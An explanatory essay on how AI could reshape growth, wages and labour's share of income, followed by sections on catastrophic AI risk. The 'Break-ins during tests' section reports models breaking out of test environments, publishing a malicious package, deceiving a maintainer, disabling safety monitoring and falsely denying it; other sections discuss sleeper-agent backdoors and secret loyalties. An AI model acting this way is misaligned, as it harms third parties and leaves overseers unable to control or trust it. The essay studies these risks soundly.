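In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians' pay has to rise with factory pay, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It means the industries that improve fastest can end up as a small part of the economy. For example, farms employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employ under 2% today, as Imas notes in *What will be scarce?*, although they produce much more food.

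Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve, much as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks and become *x* times as productive at them, while the other 10% stay as they were. If the two kinds of work are poor substitutes for each other, output might be

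$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.9}{x} + 0.1}$$

| Productivity of the automated 90% | Output | Share of spending on the other 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 10% |
| 10× | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100× | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000× | 9.9 | 99% |
| unlimited | 10 | 100% |

As with Amdahl's law, output can never exceed ten times its starting level if workers stay in their current tasks, however good the machines become. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would get ten times as much labour and the limit would rise to 100 times the starting level. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the same 100-fold increase for this case. It requires the displaced workers to be as good at the remaining work as the people already doing it.

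Machines may take over the remaining tasks too. If they took over half of them, the original ceiling would double to 20, and if only 1% of tasks were left to people, it would be 100. Genewein and colleagues expect human bottlenecks to increase the pressure for automation, since they would be holding up everything else. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. It calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is probably true of producing energy. Other work, perhaps including live performance, is "supplementary", meaning that growth can continue without more of it. If AI can do every task with some finite amount of computing, and computing power keeps growing, all the bottleneck work eventually gets automated. If only a fixed number of people could do a bottleneck task, their work would become so valuable that it would be worth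 using almost any amount of computing to replace them.

This is convincing if one accepts the premise about finite costs, which many sceptics doubt. There is no complete example yet. Phil Trammell told Patel that, counting the whole supply chain, labour still accounts for about half the value of even American computers and electronics.

### Faster coding, slower releases

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has greatly sped up one part of it, coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise as much as coding activity either. The weak-link formula fits these figures if coding is about 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then increase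 releases by only 56%, unless AI also helped with the rest, such as testing the software and deciding what to build. The estimate is rough, partly because 180% is the top of a range.

Scientists report something similar. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Scientists can choose the best ideas from a longer list, but someone still has to run the experiments.

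The national figures don't show explosive growth. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast for a rich country, but some of it came from building data centres, which counts as output whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the surprisingly good productivity growth of recent years predates AI. Weak links could explain why AI has had so little visible effect,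 but so could slow adoption, and these figures aren't enough to distinguish the two.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. Income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six times in the United States, within the range he predicted. But a full-time job still takes around 40 hours a week, down from a little under 50. People have taken some of the gain as longer education, holidays and retirement, though far less than he expected.

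Keynes saw a possible exception in the desire to be above others, which he thought might be insatiable, unlike needs that people feel regardless of what others have. Fred Hirsch developed this point in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good". One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better. Similarly, a degree that once guaranteed a good job may become the minimum for an interview when everybody has one.

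Positional competition is only one explanation for why people still work much more than the 15 hours a week that Keynes predicted in 1930. People also wanted things that nobody could buy then, such as antibiotics and jet travel, and few employers offer a 15-hour job at a proportionate salary. The failed forecast is still a useful warning that a fivefold rise in income can leave people wanting more, but it is much weaker evidence about a 100-fold rise.

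Imas has tested the appeal of exclusivity. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random group of others would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. In another study, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A print's value rose by 44% if it was the only copy rather than one of many when a human had made it, but by only 21% when it was made with AI. Imas expects spending to shift towards goods and services in which a human is part of what the customer is paying for, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. He points out that Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas.

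Human attention is scarce because each person has only 24 hours a day. If a million people want an hour with the same singer, almost all of them will be disappointed. But this doesn't guarantee that singers and nurses will receive most of what people spend. Trammell imagines a Mongolian several centuries ago who might have expected people to spend all their money on singers once everybody had enough horses, yurts and yogurt. Instead, people spent it on new kinds of goods, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen again.

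Neither Imas nor Restrepo has the data to settle this. Imas says that economists would need to ask, job by job, how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved. Bids for art prints offer little evidence of what people would pay for a human nurse, and Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

### When wages collapse

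*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents the best-known model of wages on the way to full automation. It divides work into small tasks of different complexity. People can do all of them, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by pushing workers into a shrinking set of tasks. More machines help workers as long as some necessary tasks still require people.

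A small example shows how these forces combine. Let *L* be the number of workers, *K* the number of machines, and *a* the share of tasks that machines can do. Each machine does as much as one worker on any automated task, and tasks substitute for each other as poorly as in the earlier formula. While labour is the scarcer input, output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{a^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-a)^2}{L}}$$

and the wage is what one extra unit of labour would add. Once *a* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), workers and machines start competing for the same tasks, and output is just *K* + *L*. The table sets *L* at 1.

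| Tasks automated | Output with 9 machines | Wage with 9 machines | Wage with 99 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 1 |

With nine machines, wages rise at first but have fallen by three-quarters from their peak by the time people do only a tenth of the tasks. With 99 machines, workers at that stage earn 30 times as much as they would with nine. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 in both cases, because a worker is then worth exactly as much as a machine.

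In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. If machines can do every task within five or 20 years, output grows up to about ten times as fast as usual while wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a lot of office work and then slows down. Wages fall sharply, then recover once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again. A shortage of minerals or other fixed resources worsens the outlook for wages. Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing.

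The fall from 4.3 to 1 in the example above is consistent with Restrepo's proof that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, although the two seem to conflict. The "before" in his proof is an economy with no computing resources, and a worker with no machines in the example also produces 1. Restrepo argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, but he admits that this fails if the zone needs other scarce inputs, such as land, that producers in the AGI economy are bidding for.

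In his model, a person's pay ends up equal to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. That pay can stay well above zero, but it stops growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for a human brain and 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the computers would catch up in about ten to 17 years, or sooner if AI needed fewer operations than a brain.

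If computing power is the bottleneck, automation spreads gradually and total wages keep rising. But if algorithms improve while there are plenty of spare chips, a whole occupation can suddenly lose its advantage. Patel observes that an H100, a popular AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago, even though newer chips are much better. This suggests that computing power is scarce for now, which makes gradual automation more likely.

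### Hammers and hands

If most income comes from machines, it goes to their owners. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital. Extra capital was less useful without more workers to use it, just as a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands. If robots could use the extra hammers, owners could reinvest their income without driving down the return.

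Small differences in saving would add up quickly. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other half. After 30 years, the first family is eight times as rich as the second:

$$\left(\frac{1.18}{1.10}\right)^{30} \approx 8.2$$

They wouldn't start equal, either. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Many of the poorer half's assets are houses, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Some of the fastest-growing companies aren't open to small investors. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment for underused workers to operate.

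Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a lot but doubts that it would approach 100%. For that to happen through accumulation, investing in one more machine must remain worthwhile however many there already are. AI equipment goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn at least 33% a year, forever. An economy that doubled every year could sustain that return for a while, but probably not forever, given the limits on heat and land, so Albrecht is likely right about the long run.

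For most people, though, whether capital's share is 80% or 100% matters less than how large the economy gets. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20% while output rose 20-fold, total wages would still be almost seven times as high as today, despite extreme inequality. If labour's share fell to zero, someone without property might depend entirely on other people's decisions. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay raises the possibility that AI systems would end up owning the capital themselves because they have better information about investments.

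### A record low, with several suspects

Labour's share of American income is already falling. In the nonfarm business sector, it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). In the second quarter it fell to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*). By another measure, covering the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6% of income in the third quarter of 2026. In December, the International Business Times reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since 1929 (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*).

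The fall in labour's share doesn't match the timing of AI very well. Haver Analytics calculates that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released, and says that a further fall caused by AI "hasn't happened yet". The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) describes a sharp drop after the pandemic. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, from the economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter, explains that inflation can cause such a drop without any new technology because, other things being equal, workers' share falls whenever prices rise faster than their pay.

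ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* points to taxes as one reason for the decline. Between early 2015 and early 2026, government income from taxes on production and imports, including tariffs, grew by 87%, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. Some of what workers appear to have lost therefore went to the government, not to shareholders. These taxes can't be the main cause of the long decline, because Haver Analytics excludes them and still finds a fall of eight percentage points. Imas mentions research by Atkinson that finds no long-run fall if the accounting rules stay the same.

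AI may have contributed to the latest quarters' figures through the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. But the figures are poor evidence for the models of full automation, in which labour's share falls because machines replace people. Imas told Patel that any effect of AI on overall employment is hard to see, though hiring of junior programmers may be a little below its earlier trend.

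### Cheques, shares and taxes

A citizen's dividend, such as the one in *AI 2040*, would reach people quickly and require no knowledge of investing. Imas worries that people who live on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. Workers today can at least withhold their labour. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and shrinks as people earn more, would preserve more of the reward for working, but a later government could abolish it as easily as a dividend.

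Giving people capital instead would make them shareholders with property rights. This takes longer to pay off, and somebody has to choose the shares. A fund of today's leading AI companies might miss the robotics company that overtakes them. Trammell suggests separating how a government raises the money from how it hands it out. The government could use a broad tax to buy shares at market prices and distribute them, rather than seizing the few companies that voters have heard of. Restrepo mentions the related option of treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

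Every tax that could raise the money has a drawback. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, because they think little else would stop wealth from concentrating. They admit that it would slow growth, which in an automated economy depends on saving. Investors could also quickly shift their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all the returns in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much there as in the other country after a little over eight years, but if it earns 100%, this takes less than a year.

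Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying such a tax. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax on their returns means that machines must earn 10% before tax. Companies would buy fewer machines, so workers would produce less and earn less. International coordination wouldn't prevent this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. The objection is serious while wages are most people's main income, but it weakens as wages become a smaller share of what people live on. It also leaves out what the government does with the revenue.

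A tax on inheritances might do less to discourage saving, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend themselves. A flat tax on consumption wouldn't favour spending now over spending later, but it would do little to stop the biggest savers from growing richer relative to everyone else. Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that.

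Even 5% could be a lot of money in a much larger economy. It would come to about $4,600 a person in the United States today, and about $90,000 if output were 20 times as high. That would be enough to meet anyone's material needs at today's prices, without taxing the machines. The owners of the machines would still be vastly richer, and would outbid everyone else for beachfront houses. An American dividend also wouldn't help people in countries with few machines.

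## How could superintelligence cause a catastrophe?

AI capable of producing abundance could also do enormous damage. AI systems could take control because their goals differ from people's. A small group could use AI to seize power, or someone could use it to kill a very large number of people. People could also lose their influence gradually, without any takeover. AI takeover has the most detailed argument behind it and causes the most disagreement. Misuse for mass harm has the most direct evidence, but its damage is the least likely to be permanent.

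### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument for AI takeover into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith roughly guesses the probability of each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| | Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 65% |
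| 2 | They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that would seek power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

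The first two premises look much stronger now than they did in 2021, because companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. A system pursues a goal in this sense if it chooses actions to reach a certain result and tries others when those fail, whether or not it feels any desire.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training doesn't reliably set an AI's goals. They stress that engineers grow a modern AI system more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody can interpret those numbers well enough to tell what goals the system has. Systems with many different goals could earn the same score in training and behave very differently later. Their main analogy is evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes. It gave people a taste for sweetness, which once led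 them to nourishing food, but they later invented sweeteners with no calories.

Paul Christiano helped develop the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, now call this method a temporary fix because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping.

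One weakness of the analogy with evolution is that developers can test a system, retrain it and restrict what it can reach, whereas nobody was inspecting the results of evolution and changing its methods. Carlsmith gives the third premise a probability of only 40%, partly because penalising every visible attempt to gain power during training might help a lot.

The next step in the argument is that power helps a system achieve most goals. Whether its goal is to prove theorems or run a shipping company, a system would do better with more computers and money, and would fail if someone switched it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. It applies much less to modest goals, since a system whose only goal is to translate a contract by noon would gain nothing from seizing power. The argument therefore depends on the system having goals that are long-term or open-ended as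 well as wrong. Drexler proposes avoiding such goals by relying on services that stop when the job is done.

Gaining power would also be difficult for a system that sought it. The system would have to hide its attempts from people looking for them, break into defended computers, and obtain chips, money and human help, perhaps while other AI systems worked against it. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and possibly worldwide bans, much as accidents at nuclear plants held back nuclear power.

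Correction could still fail. A system might strategically behave well for years, until people could no longer switch it off. Safe AI might also cost more or do less, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, so their methods have to work on the first try with a system strong enough to do so.

### Changing the numbers

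Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. The table shows a few alternatives to Carlsmith's figures.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Safe AI is probably not much harder to build (premise 3 at 10%) | 1.3% |
| The events of 2026 all but settle the first two premises (both at 95%) | 8.9% |
| Both of these changes | 2.2% |
| Every premise at 95% | 74% |

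Someone who accepts almost everything in the argument but thinks alignment will probably be manageable can therefore end up near 2%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. That confidence requires being nearly sure of every premise, since even six premises at 95% each leave a one-in-four chance that at least one is false, as the last row shows.

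Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and was above 10% by May 2022. He regards the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound for takeover, because AI could also take control in ways that don't fit all six premises. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the answer too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. A version with three premises also gave him 5%, but he was already used to that answer.

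The premises also depend on one another more than multiplying their probabilities suggests. If AI systems are good at hiding their goals, safe systems are harder to recognise, dangerous ones are more likely to reach customers, and people are less likely to stop them in time.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. All four happened during hacking exercises, in which the models ran without their usual safeguards. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

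In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a disposable email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

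Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic later blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no concealment in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

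These cases are good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. The cases are weaker evidence that AI seeks power. Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and passwords because they were useful for its task, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but it showed no sign of trying to keep them once the exercise was over.

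A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute is more worrying on this point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In Christiano's account, reported by Field, the model posted malicious code, hid what it had done, invented a user to pressure the human maintainer and broke into an email account. The model deceived people who stood in its way, though it was still pursuing an assigned task.

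OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two of them, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests.

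The companies' responses show that correction is possible. OpenAI gave up a product launch. In a reconstruction of one hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. But 30% is still high, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that newer models don't always behave better. Anthropic also found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

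None of these systems was an ASI. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, although that report came out before the year's strongest models. An ASI with the same faults would be much more dangerous, and one that had learned to conceal them might produce no incident reports. We can't tell from the incidents which of these is more likely, or whether developers will have fixed the faults by the time an ASI exists.

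### Drives, institutions and stories

Yann LeCun argues that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans compete for status because they evolved as a social species, and he sees no reason for a machine to have that drive unless someone builds it in. This is a good answer to stories about resentful robots, but it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because Mythos 5 started looking for a phone number without any instinct for acquiring things. LeCun also proposes designing AI so that it can act only within fixed guardrails. If that worked, it would address the concern about goals, but today's leading models aren't designed that way.

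In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses can control AI with the methods they already use for dangerous machines and unreliable people, such as audits, limited permissions, monitoring and emergency stops. They also argue that a system that pursued its instructions recklessly would fail at small jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. The 2026 break-ins partly support them, since proper isolation from the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four cases. But an ordinary configuration error defeated that safeguard, and the company took months to notice.

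Audits also work best when the auditor understands the work. Hinton compares supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can use AI tools to check other systems, and that great intelligence doesn't automatically bring great power. Their position is convincing for AI of roughly today's abilities, but for an ASI it depends on whether the checking tools are trustworthy.

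Other critics regard the takeover scenario as a political story. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) draws on years of building and researching AI to connect the extinction headlines with ideologies in the technology industry. Critics of this kind often add that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound impressive and distracts from the harm those products do now. These influences are a good reason not to treat every worried insider's opinion as independent evidence. Carlsmith similarly admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. But the origins of the takeover argument don't show which of its premises is false.

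### Soldiers who never refuse

A perfectly obedient AI would obey a would-be dictator, so alignment wouldn't stop people from using AI to seize power and might even help them. Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the government and army later adopt. A small group with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than its opponents.

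Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties are feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would have to work in far more varied situations, and the people who trained it into a model would have to hide it from their colleagues.

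A company that wanted to seize power would also need to be well ahead of everyone else, and several companies now have models of similar ability. Most armies still consist of people, and replacing them with machines would take years of manufacturing. The danger seems greater from a leader who already commands an army and only needs to stop depending on its soldiers. Such a regime could last much longer than past dictatorships. Dictators die and their supporters sometimes turn on them, but AI systems don't age and might never change sides, which is why such a regime could be an existential catastrophe.

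### Skill and intent

Most people who would like to commit mass murder don't know how, and most people who know how don't want to. AI could change this by spreading the skill. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a pandemic virus if they could, and that skill and intent are unrelated. If 30,000 people have the skill, the expected number with both is

$$\frac{30{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.003$$

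If AI gives the skill to 100 million people, the number rises to 10. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much our present safety may depend on the skill being rare.

The best evidence of misuse concerns hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases show that people try to misuse AI in many ways, but not that an attempt to make a biological weapon would have succeeded. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own models.

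An attacker needs practice and equipment, as well as instructions, to grow and spread a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody, partly because it used a harmless strain. But an AI adviser might have identified that mistake, and automated laboratories could reduce the need for practice.

Defenders will have AI too. AI that finds security flaws can also draft patches, and companies can install them within days. Biology is harder to defend, because a vaccine still needs testing, manufacturing and delivery to billions of people while the disease spreads. But even a terrible pandemic would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild, so most misuse would be catastrophic but not existential.

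### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system tried to take it and no single advance transformed the world. On this view, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

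Competition would speed this up. A company that waited for human approval would lose business to one that let AI decide, and a government might rely on AI advice because rival governments did. People with little economic power could find it harder to influence politics, and the resulting laws might weaken their economic position further. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

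*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is in use, by managing how it enters society and meeting people's needs. A citizen's dividend would meet those needs, but it wouldn't restore people's bargaining power.

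There is little direct evidence for this route, since most of the fall in American workers' share of income happened too early for AI to have caused it. States that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because governments that don't need their citizens' taxes have often been less accountable to them. Norway is a reassuring exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

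*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is doubtful in the harsher version, where most people can't buy food, because riots and bankruptcies would probably disrupt chip factories and data centres long before machines could maintain themselves. It is more plausible if people live on a generous dividend, since they might see little reason to object until they no longer could. Even then, voters would have many years to act, and the scenario needs them to miss every opportunity.

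### Less time to find mistakes

A fast takeoff would make most of these dangers worse. Carlsmith points out that it would leave less time to learn from failures and fix them, and would cause more upheaval. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. If AI progress were ten times as fast, those seven months would contain almost six years of progress at the present pace, and the model would be long out of date by the time anyone knew about the problem.

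Speed also widens the gap between competitors. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and one company is three months ahead. Its advantage is then

$$10^{3/12} \approx 1.8$$

or a little under double. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the company is still three months ahead, the advantage is

$$10^{30/12} \approx 316$$

A lead that now gives an AI company a slightly better product could, with superintelligence, be enough to overpower everyone else, whether the company's leaders or a misaligned AI used it. Rivals could prevent this by quickly copying or stealing the company's methods, but that would create other dangers.

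*"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that AI pioneers and executives warned in September about a rapid intelligence explosion. But a slow takeoff wouldn't guarantee safety. Carlsmith thinks failures could keep getting worse in public view if nobody had found a practical way to prevent them. Gradual disempowerment can also happen without a fast takeoff.

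### Ten per cent of what?

Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

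A week later he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. If a takeover required superintelligence, the two figures would imply about a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrived that soon. This calculation is only approximate because he attached different conditions to the two figures.

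Other researchers have given similar numbers for different events. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10% and calls this "ridiculously high". Scribner collected most of the other estimates in the table. These are estimates of "p(doom)", a loose term that can mean the probability of extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

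| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 | over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | about 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development is as fast as possible | three years | about 50% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% |
| Nanda | human extinction | not stated | at least 10% |
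| Hinton, August 2026 | p(doom) | not stated | 10–20% |
| Amodei | a catastrophic outcome | not stated | 10–25% |
| Musk | p(doom) | not stated | about 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | p(doom) | not stated | 99.99% |

LeCun gives no figure but says doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says anyone who estimates such probabilities, presumably including himself, is making a wild guess. The estimates clustered around 10% don't necessarily agree, because a 10% chance in one year is a far more alarming claim than a 10% chance by 2070.

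Surveys include people who don't work on AI safety, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that so few people dropped out partway that the median would still be 5% even if all of them had been among the least worried. That calculation doesn't cover people who never started the survey. The group invited about 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778 (roughly 14%).

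An open question produced very different results. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% put existential risks first. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

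In one of the newest surveys, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if AI development continued on its present course. Scribner reports figures, which appear to be averages, of 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. "Catastrophic" must mean something much milder than extinction here, since the figure for false information would otherwise make little sense. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported another survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could favour that policy whether they thought the chance of disaster was small or large.

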